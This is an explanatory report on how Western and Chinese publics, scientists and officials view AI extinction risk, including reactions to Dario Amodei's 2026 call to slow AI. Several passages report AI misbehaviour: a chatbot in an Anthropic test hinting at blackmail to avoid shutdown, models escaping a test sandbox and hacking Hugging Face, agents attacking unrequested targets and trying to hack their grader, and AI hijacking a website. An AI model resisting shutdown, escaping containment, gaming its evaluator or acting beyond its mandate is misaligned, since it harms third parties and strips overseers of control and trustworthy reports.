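In the United States and Britain, campaigners spend large sums to persuade the public that AI could wipe out humanity. Some of China's most eminent computer scientists say much the same, but mostly to officials, conference audiences and foreigners. In the few surveys that include the question, extinction isn't people's main worry about AI in either China or the West.

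### How the warnings spread in the West

In 2023, two texts made the fear of an AI catastrophe respectable. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but no leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed the statement, so the heads of companies building frontier models were now publicly warning that the technology might kill everyone.

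Altman already held this view in 2015, when he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, contrasts this statement with the silence of Chinese founders on the subject. A warning from the head of an AI company gets far more press than one from a professor, but it also leads people to suspect that the company is advertising how powerful its product is. Chinese technology sites made that complaint about Anthropic's Mythos.

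Until recently, the movement mostly tried to persuade elites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants meant to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Many people who started out through these nonprofits and grants now work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Some of the same groups now also pay to reach ordinary viewers.

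ControlAI, a British campaign group, has reached far more people by paying established YouTube creators than through its own channel. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video that the group paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million. An episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship supported about a dozen creators, including one who used to make videos about novels, on condition that 60% of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The trailer for a documentary, The AI Doc, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

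AI companies supply some of the material for these warnings. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that justified replacing "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views.

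The ten million views don't measure how many people were frightened, though, because some of the sponsored videos are about how fast AI is improving and leave out the most dire forecasts. Hank Green, the star of SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the other side seriously.

The campaign has also found political allies who may not share its central fear. The right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both endorsed a declaration that calls for keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump oppose the campaigners, calling them "doomers" and accusing them of holding America back. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, an OpenAI executive blamed inflammatory doomer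 rhetoric. Americans who have never watched a video about runaway AI may well have heard of the people who fear it, even if only from these opponents.

### Do ordinary Westerners share the fear?

Few people seem to count catastrophe as their main worry about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that in its research the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This result is easier to believe because the foundation would surely have preferred the opposite.

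But a low ranking doesn't measure how many people think extinction is possible. In a YouGov poll of about 1,000 American adults in 2023, 17% thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. The research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April of that year and got lower estimates when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years. In the same poll, AI came last in a list of possible causes of extinction, and 72% of people worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many Americans seem willing to tell a pollster that AI might end humanity, but rarely think about it otherwise.

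Even so, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause in AI development and 25% would oppose it, and YouGov found slightly more support. This is weak evidence that people fear extinction, because they could also want a pause to protect their jobs or because they distrust the companies.

The percentages date from 2023, before the paid videos and before AI agents could work for hours by themselves. Seismic's ranking is newer but doesn't measure how strong the fear is, so the share of Westerners who think extinction is likely could have risen a lot while extinction stayed at the bottom of the list.

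Western AI researchers as a group don't rank catastrophe as their top concern either. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of respondents named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their biggest worry, and it didn't make the top ten concerns. The other 97% must include some people who take the danger seriously but worry more about something else. Still, the signers of the 2023 statement are more alarmed than most of their profession.

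### The Chinese scientists who warn

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi Jinping has praised him in a public letter. In July 2024, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Few of the Western signers have been so blunt. Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about existential risk.

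Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the 2023 letter and the extinction statement. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua University, also signed the extinction statement and later served as a senior adviser to an international scientific report on AI safety.

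Zeng's reasoning differs somewhat from that of Western campaigners. At the end of April 2026, he and Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, joined a discussion on Capitol Hill by video at Sanders's invitation. In the transcript, Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng says nobody has scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. But he calls AI a "mirror" because it learns its bad behaviour from human data. His institute sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for every one. Zeng therefore thinks people might teach an AI to be "super altruistic" by treating weaker creatures better themselves. He respectfully disagreed with another panellist, David Krueger, whose picture of the future was bleaker.

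Xue was more concerned with institutions. He called international efforts to control AI fragmented and not very effective. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governments that move more slowly than the technology, and rivalry between the main AI powers.

The reaction to the event shows how awkward this position can be. Part of the American audience that Xue and Zeng addressed objected to their taking part at all. Fox News reported that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny" for associating with Chinese officials, and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

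Other scientists have said less abroad and more at home:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass people, and was unsure whether it would be an angel or a devil. He signed the 2023 letter but later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.
- Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve at the same rate as ability. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.
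- Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was thinking mostly of unreliable systems and deepfakes. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

These examples come from Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which concludes that such remarks are probably not just a show for foreigners, since many of the speeches were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some scientists may still want to be seen as members of a far-sighted global elite, and others avoid contradicting party policy. But where the party hasn't settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom to speak their minds. The essay also finds some of their ideas vague, as if few people had challenged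 those ideas.

Foreigners also give such warnings at official events. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that developing powerful AI was like keeping a tiger cub as a pet. He said the owner has to get rid of it or make sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the same conference.

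In June 2026 Wired reported from a large AI conference in Beijing, under a headline saying China's top AI experts were alarmed too. The programme included a session on AI that improves itself, but Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* summarises the warning as being that competition without cooperation could lead to catastrophic cybersecurity failures. The remark Semafor quotes, that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", came from a scientist at MIT. The Wired article suggests worry among Chinese researchers, but Yao's and Zeng's own words are better evidence that some of them fear extinction.

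### What the state says about losing control

Chinese officials publicly discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe. In September 2024, an AI safety framework issued under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control. The regulator sharpened this passage a year later, according to *Explained*, a Reuters article on the website of the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that governments must "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, has an interest in showing that China would cooperate, so it leaves out less encouraging remarks.

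The strongest official warning so far came in mid-November 2026, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, knows of no stronger language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take the Qiushi article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it contains no call to slow down.

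Officials and scientists have different aims when they talk about loss of control. Yao and Zeng want people to change course. The state presents loss of control as another problem that good administration will prevent, much as the AI+ plan does with unemployment. Someone who reads only the official version could reasonably conclude that the government already has the problem under control.

### CnAISDA

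In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. They describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Those institutes are government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack.

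CnAISDA took more than a year to set up. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. The following month the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without saying which risks it meant. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become that institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA ended up as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from choosing one group.

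CnAISDA takes the risk of catastrophe more seriously than some of its foreign counterparts. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. But CnAISDA shows few signs of testing models itself, although some of its members do, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its main jobs are to represent China abroad and to advise officials at home. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports it largely in order to take part in international discussions.

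This is a victory for the worried scientists, but most Chinese people have probably never heard of it. It gives Yao, Xue and their colleagues better access to foreign governments and perhaps to their own. Its work doesn't include explaining the danger to the public.

### What Chinese students thought in 2024

The most detailed survey of Chinese opinion on extinction from AI is from April 2024. Two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua. The results appeared that August in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*. The researchers recruited students through "Treehole", online forums open only to current members of each university, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each. They checked the students' internet addresses and WeChat accounts to exclude outsiders and repeat answers.

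17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of extinction, AI that pursues the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

People often cite that last place as evidence of a peculiarly Chinese calm, but Americans had put AI last as well. The researchers borrowed many of their questions from American polls, which allows a rough comparison:

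| | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | 17% agree | 44% very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| AI's place among causes of extinction | Last | Last (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Pause large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities) |
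| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% (Rethink Priorities) |

The students were much less likely than Americans to expect extinction or want a pause, but more of them worried about AI in daily life. Perhaps students at two universities with leading AI departments think about the technology more often than the average American adult does.

The students also ranked the risks of AI itself. Surveillance received the most first-place votes, at 27%, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. When the researchers counted the full rankings, misinformation was second and existential risk third. That is still higher than Seismic found in the West, where existential risk came last among worries about AI. The two surveys listed different worries, so this doesn't show that Chinese students fear extinction more than Westerners do. But AI's last place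 among causes of extinction is a poor guide to how much people worry about existential risk compared with AI's other risks.

The survey has serious limits. The respondents were students at China's two most selective universities, about 60% of them were men, and they chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider Chinese public thinks. The American polls took place a year earlier, just after the open letter, when the topic was in the news, and "agree" isn't the same answer as "somewhat likely". Above all, the students answered before DeepSeek's R1, OpenClaw and most of the warnings described here.

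In an earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng directs, 27% supported a six-month pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. The total of 33% is close to the students' 35%. Neither survey used a representative sample of the population, and no newer Chinese poll appears to have asked about extinction. Ipsos, KPMG and Edelman have since questioned more typical samples, but about benefits, trust and nervousness in general.

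### Is something missing between the experts and the public?

China has scientists who fear an AI catastrophe, and the Ipsos poll found that many Chinese citizens are nervous about AI. But no movement like the Western one has connected the two groups, possibly because nobody in China is allowed to build one or would gain from doing so. In the West, campaigners turn vague unease into a public argument, with a vocabulary, a list of demands and politicians who take them up. Without such campaigners, worried scientists and citizens in China may never discover that they have concerns in common.

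Money is a large part of this. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent work in China receives almost nothing. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two interested donors among them could fund a whole field. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly stick to approved causes such as health and education. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or find an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. A Chinese group similar to ControlAI could therefore not easily rely on foreign donations.

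There are also few jobs in AI safety. The article describes meetings with many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on it full-time, but outside a few doctoral programmes and official posts they would have had to treat it as a hobby. Those posts are in state-backed institutions that mostly do other work. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) adds that the Chinese officials and researchers who deal with frontier risks appear to have much less authority than the security and industry ministries.

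Chinese companies also publish little that campaigners can use. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Spartz's "murder" video, by contrast, was possible only because Anthropic had published the unflattering details in a public paper. Lee thinks Chinese developers worry more about politically sensitive output, which can put their business at risk much sooner than a runaway model could.

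Some volunteers are trying to bring Western writing on AI safety to Chinese readers. In *On Social Reality in China*, the Chinese-American blogger alkjash (2026) mentions several new projects, including Babel Translation and a Zhihu account called Thoughts Memo. These projects reach far fewer people than SciShow, and translated essays may also strengthen the impression that AI safety is a foreign concern.

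The Chinese authorities remove some posts about AI, but they don't suppress the idea of catastrophe as such. In September 2026, the state-run Guangming Online carried a Global Times article with "Doomsday Warning" in the headline, which Cowhig (2026) has translated. It covered the fear of three Anthropic researchers, reported by Axios two days earlier, that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese readers can easily find the warning, but they have no organisation to join and no politician who will take the matter up against the government's wishes.

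Other accounts suggest that a movement would attract few people anyway, because most find the scenario remote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says that doomsday warnings seem distant and Western to many in China. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?* gives a fuller version of the same report. In it, Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety at Tsinghua, says most people in the industry and in his own circle dismiss the possibility of AI getting out of control because they think the technology is at too early a stage.

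In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal article, engineers at leading Chinese laboratories say an existential threat looks far off because they believe they are months or more behind the Americans. Zilan Qian suggests there that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. Z.AI is less relaxed than those engineers. Tang Jie, a co-founder, told employees in July that the company would pursue AI that improves itself, and would also put billions of dollars into understanding how its models make decisions.

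Nearly all of this testimony comes from the technology elite, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The student survey is the best evidence that people find the scenario remote, since nearly two thirds of respondents rejected the possibility outright, but it covers only a small and privileged group.

The two explanations are also compatible, because people may find an idea remote when nobody has made the case for it. In the student survey, half thought that AI would eventually be more intelligent than people, but only about a third as many thought it could threaten human existence. Among Americans, the share who expected extinction was about two thirds of the share who expected AI to overtake people. The figures come from different polls with different wording, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it may arise because Western campaigners spend their money explaining why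 AI that is cleverer than us might kill us. The students may not have heard that argument, or they may have heard it and rejected it, and the survey doesn't show which.

Western campaigners have spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars warning about AI. A large minority of Americans now tell pollsters that it could cause human extinction, but the public still worries more about jobs and relationships. A similar campaign in China might persuade many more people that a catastrophe is possible without making it their main worry.

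## How did China receive the American call to slow AI in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and his main rivals backed him the same day. Chinese officials and commentators responded within two days. Most attacked the parts of his plan that would keep China behind, and several agreed that AI might get out of control. There is much less evidence of what ordinary Chinese people thought.

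### What had alarmed Americans

The alarm had been growing since July. During a test, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times article that Cowhig quotes. Amodei signed it too.

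Much of the worry was about recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had said that models might soon design their own successors and that companies should be ready to slow down together if they did, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day, Axios published its report on the three Anthropic researchers who feared for humanity's survival.

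The same week, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Americans were hearing that AI was dangerous and that China was stealing it, and Amodei's plan addressed both concerns.

### What Amodei proposed

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked companies to keep improving their most capable models, but more slowly, and to spend the extra time on testing, security and research into how models work and how to make them behave as intended. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models could barely act on their own then. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Amodei now called the situation "totally different" and thought an extra year or two could substantially reduce the risk.

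Amodei's main evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. The attack caused very little financial loss, but in passages quoted by NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), he described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" and feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) adds that he had in mind a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

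The plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators check their safety work, with nearly the same access as employees. Next, leading companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards. Finally, governments with different political systems, including China's, would coordinate.

Amodei attached conditions to the third step. He wrote that it would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead in AI, so democracies should slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead. He argued that they should also keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on distillation and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Any agreement with China would need strict verification, he wrote, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage.

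According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, though they did not all promise the same thing. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own idea for a standards body. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", days after dismissing an Anthropic researcher's extinction warning as a "psy op".

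President Trump disagreed. The next day he said that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks suggested that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own.

### What the Chinese state objected to

Global Times replied on 13 September with a commentary that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It accused Amodei of using safety as cover for containing China and called the plan hypocritical and short-sighted. But according to HK01, the commentary described loss of control as a real problem that all of humanity shares. It argued that shutting out China, one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, would make that problem worse.

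Global Times had carried the Anthropic researchers' "doomsday warning" three days earlier, so its objection was to an American plan that dealt with the danger by keeping China behind. The earlier article may also have suited the paper because it made American companies look reckless.

On Monday the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the reply that foreign newspapers quoted most. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes him in English as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He was probably objecting to talk of China as a threat, though the English wording sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI catastrophe. The Chinese text in 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, is more ambiguous. In it Guo spoke of people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives",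 and the Reuters question he was answering mentioned both the call to slow down and the claim that China's strength in AI might endanger national security.

Some foreign reports made the reply sound broader than it was. A Wall Street Journal report published in Mint said the ministry had described American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering and part of a Cold War playbook, but the Cold War phrase came from Global Times.

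The Chinese complaint has some merit. Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown designed to keep it in second place, so China would gain only a lower risk of disaster. A government that thinks the disaster is far off has little reason to accept. Amodei could answer that an unverified promise from Beijing would be worth little, and he told CBS that he didn't know whether a worldwide "speed limit" was possible. The disagreement is largely about which country a slowdown would disadvantage, and it would exist even if both governments feared AI equally.

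### Chen Yixin's six dangers

On the day of the Global Times commentary, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the magazine China Cyberspace. Chen runs the country's main civilian intelligence agency. The financial portal JRJ reproduces his six dangers, in this order:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the political system.
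2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of the change.
3. Foreign spies can collect secrets on a larger scale, and careless Chinese users leak them by giving sensitive information to foreign AI products. Chen also mentions the "lobster", a nickname for the agent OpenClaw.
4. Certain countries use their lead in AI to hold others back with export controls and closed technology.
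5. Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions could disrupt society faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

In nearly all of Chen's examples, the danger comes from people who use AI against China or use it carelessly. The list doesn't include AI that pursues its own aims. It also omits human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

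Thorbecke treats the order of Chen's list as a ranking of Beijing's fears. Chen numbers the dangers without saying that the first is the worst, though it would be odd for him to put the party's hold on power anywhere but first. His job also explains much of the list, since a minister responsible for catching spies will tend to write about them. An American counterpart might produce a similar list with China as the enemy.

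Chen's proposals include a monitoring platform and regular safety guides for companies and government departments. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Chen also calls for more research on chips and software and faster construction of computing centres. Chen is therefore asking for more Chinese AI as a defence against other countries' AI, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei wanted.

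Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the essay as a warning before talks between American and Chinese officials. In comments that the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal takes from The New York Times, he says Beijing sees AI safety as a contest with an adversary and won't give up control of data or political security for an international agreement. His view fits well with Chen's essay, but less well with Xi Jinping's call in July for governments to work together to prevent loss of control over AI.

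### Commentators and the wish to catch up

The Shanghai-based news site Guancha complained that Americans bring up China whether they want AI to speed up or slow down. Its article presents Amodei as torn between fear that AI will run out of control and fear that China will overtake America. But the article ends by citing Western warnings that AI may already have begun to escape control.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, similarly thought that Amodei's call reflected both a real increase in risk and continued hostility to China, according to World Journal.

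锦缎 (Jinduan), a business commentary account, made a more detailed argument in an article that appeared on the Phoenix portal on 14 September. The article argues that when competitors all ask for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or the leaders want to make their lead permanent, and that the cruellest possibility is that both are true. It takes the danger seriously, noting that the agents in the Hugging Face attack sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them, and it calls this behaviour loss of control.

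Jinduan was more suspicious of the timing. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and its growth had begun to slow. Its annualized revenue rose by $17 billion in May, $13 billion in June and $5 billion in July, to about $65 billion. A company in that position might prefer its rivals to slow too. However, Anthropic had already called for a possible slowdown in early June, just after its best month, so slowing growth can't be the whole explanation.

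Some people in Chinese technology circles more bluntly call such warnings "fear marketing", according to a New York Times report of 27 September, as summarised by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. Like the other criticism here, this comes mainly from journalists and commentators, and the people who run China's AI laboratories may think differently.

Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic announced Mythos in April and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August Z.AI said it had done so. The reasons for matching it are defensive as well as commercial, since a country with its own model of this kind can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. People who reason this way see a dangerous American model as a reason to speed up.

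Chinese labs may also expect Americans to do much of the safety work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that the labs see themselves as "fast followers", who can copy solutions after American companies have struggled with the hard problems. If Chorzempa is right, an American slowdown would let Chinese labs catch up and also produce safety research they could use.

### Does a shortage of chips make runaway AI look distant?

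Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the most specific explanation for the different reactions in an essay for The New York Times. He argues that American companies fear a takeoff, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control of the process, because they think it may be close. Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they think takeoff is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing chips and spreading AI through the economy.

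Computing power matters here because AI research depends on experiments. An AI system that proposes a hundred ways to improve its successor still has to test them, which takes large numbers of chips. American export controls limit how many of the best chips Chinese companies can buy. A Chinese laboratory might therefore have a very good automated researcher but too few chips to run most of its experiments without long delays.

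In an essay quoted by Thompson, Zilan Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine sudden, explosive progress in software. China has many robot makers but few advanced chips, and America has the reverse, so researchers in both countries may be predicting the kind of progress they are best equipped to make.

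Chan's argument explains why a Chinese laboratory would see no need to slow its own work, but not why anyone in China should feel safe. If takeoff happened in California, a shortage of chips in Beijing wouldn't protect people there, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already reached other people's computers. Other dangers don't depend on takeoff. Chan thinks that Chinese models are nearly as powerful as American ones and probably pose many of the same risks, such as helping terrorists design biological weapons.

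The argument is about companies and officials, and it doesn't easily extend to the public. Very few ordinary Doubao users will have an opinion on how many chips recursive self-improvement requires.

### Chinese interest in AGI and fear of losing control

Several facts make it hard to divide the two countries into frightened Americans who chase AGI and calm Chinese who don't. The clearest is that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. He rarely speaks in public, but a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors showed his commitment. Thompson dates the meeting to May 2026, while CNN describes a leaked call with investors in July. These may be two separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

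In the remarks CNN reported, Liang said the biggest difference between Chinese and American laboratories was access to the most advanced chips, followed by China's lack of investment. The leak supports Chan on the shortage of computing power, but it also shows that Liang hasn't given up on AGI because of it. People tend to sound ambitious when they talk to investors, though Liang wasn't trying to impress the public.

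Other Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without human help. The self-improvement work that Z.AI's Tang Jie announced in July is called the "Touch High Project" and is due to run for the next two years. Coxon resigned from Anthropic over this same kind of research.

Officials were also preparing for AI that escapes control. On 14 September, the day Guo spoke of "threat narratives", the internet regulator published the 2026 version of its safety framework. Earlier versions had already warned about loss of control, and this one adds that AI is getting better at deceiving people and acting on their behalf, according to Mint. A senior official at the regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents, Chan reports.

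Chen's own ministry soon addressed the subject his essay had left out. On 17 September, China News Service reported that the ministry had released details of AI "hijacking" a website and secretly building an "underground forum". The essay therefore doesn't cover all of the ministry's concerns, let alone those of the whole government.

### What ordinary people said

CNN asked people in China about AI that month. Xu Jingyuan, a 22-year-old business student from Beijing, thought that people had created the technology to serve humanity and should see it as a convenience rather than something to fear. He was sure that the government could manage the risks. Shi Hongchao, a 51-year-old from the north-eastern province of Liaoning, said that everyone he knew was either talking about AI or already using it.

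Neither Shi nor Xu addressed Amodei's plan. Shi described how common AI has become, which someone quite worried about it could also say. Xu rejected fear, but he was speaking to an American broadcaster under his own name, and confidence in the government is the safest thing a Chinese student can express in that situation. He may well have meant it. His remark about convenience is easier to take at face value because it resembles what many Chinese users say about AI when nobody has asked them about the government.

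Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, told CNN that most people in China first meet AI as a cheap product and only later as a subject of debate, so they judge it by what it does for them. This explanation fits both men and is plausible, though many Americans also met AI as a free chatbot and still view it much less favourably.

Comments on Weibo, Zhihu and WeChat would be better evidence than two interviews, but nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how users there responded to Amodei. The most popular comments wouldn't settle the question, because readers who reply to a Global Times commentary have just read that the plan is an attack on China, and many will respond to that claim rather than to the danger of AI.

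In official statements, Chen warned of hostile forces, spies and foreign software, and the regulator warned of AI that deceives people. Xu and Shi mentioned none of this in their interviews. If they are at all typical, ordinary people were calmer about AI that month than their government, and weren't simply repeating its warnings. But officials had also been telling them for years that AI would improve their lives, and that message may have influenced them more.

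Foreign headlines mostly missed this difference because they treated China as if it had one opinion. Within about two weeks, Mint ran a headline that began "China also thinks AI could kill us", Kyle Chan's essay appeared under "China is scared of AI", and Minval Politika said that China was not afraid of an AI doomsday. The first two articles rely mostly on officials and the technology industry, and the third on researchers and a general account of Chinese attitudes. A reader of all three would not learn whether someone like Shi thinks about the end of the world, or what he thinks about it.

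## What do people in China worry about?

Most of what pollsters and reporters have learned about Chinese worries over AI is about work. The polls seem to contradict each other, with between under 10% and more than 85% of respondents worried about their jobs or the job market. The public disputes are easier to interpret, because in most of them particular people stood to lose a job, a wage or control of their own voice.

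### Do the polls on jobs contradict each other?

In a 2026 University College London survey, under 10% of people in China worried that AI would reduce job openings. But in a September 2025 Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 Chinese internet users, nearly 80% worried that their professional skills would lose value, ChinaTalk reports.

Both results could be right, because they describe different fears. An accountant may be sure that companies will keep hiring accountants and still fear that ten years of experience will count for little once a graduate with a chatbot can do the same work. A report by Tencent's survey arm and Fudan University supports this reading. According to China News Service, 54.3% of respondents worried about AI taking their job, while 62.0% worried about losing their place to somebody who knows AI better, which can happen even if the number of jobs stays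 the same.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict. If more than half of respondents fear that AI will take their job, one would expect more than a tenth to fear a shortage of jobs, unless they think AI will create new ones. China Newsweek's September survey is even harder to reconcile with the others. Only 5.2% of its respondents worried that AI would replace their core skills, while Tencent found a similar fear in almost 80%. Neither sample was representative, but sampling alone can hardly explain a gap of 75 points. The question format seems a likelier reason, because asking people to pick one main worry from a list produces a much lower figure than asking about each worry separately.

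The figure of 71.59%, which ChinaTalk attributes to People's Daily, is the easiest to misread as a measure of worry about AI. It comes from *青年关注十大话题（2025）* (2025), a survey by People's Tribune, a magazine that People's Daily runs. In April 2025, the survey asked 4,273 students and young workers to choose the ten topics they followed most from a list of 20. "High-quality employment and the impact of AI technology" was chosen by 71.59% of them and came second, after the cost of housing and city life. If everyone used all ten choices, the average topic would be chosen by 50% of them, even if nobody worried about any of the topics. The topic also combines AI with the general shortage of good jobs, which would worry young people even without AI.

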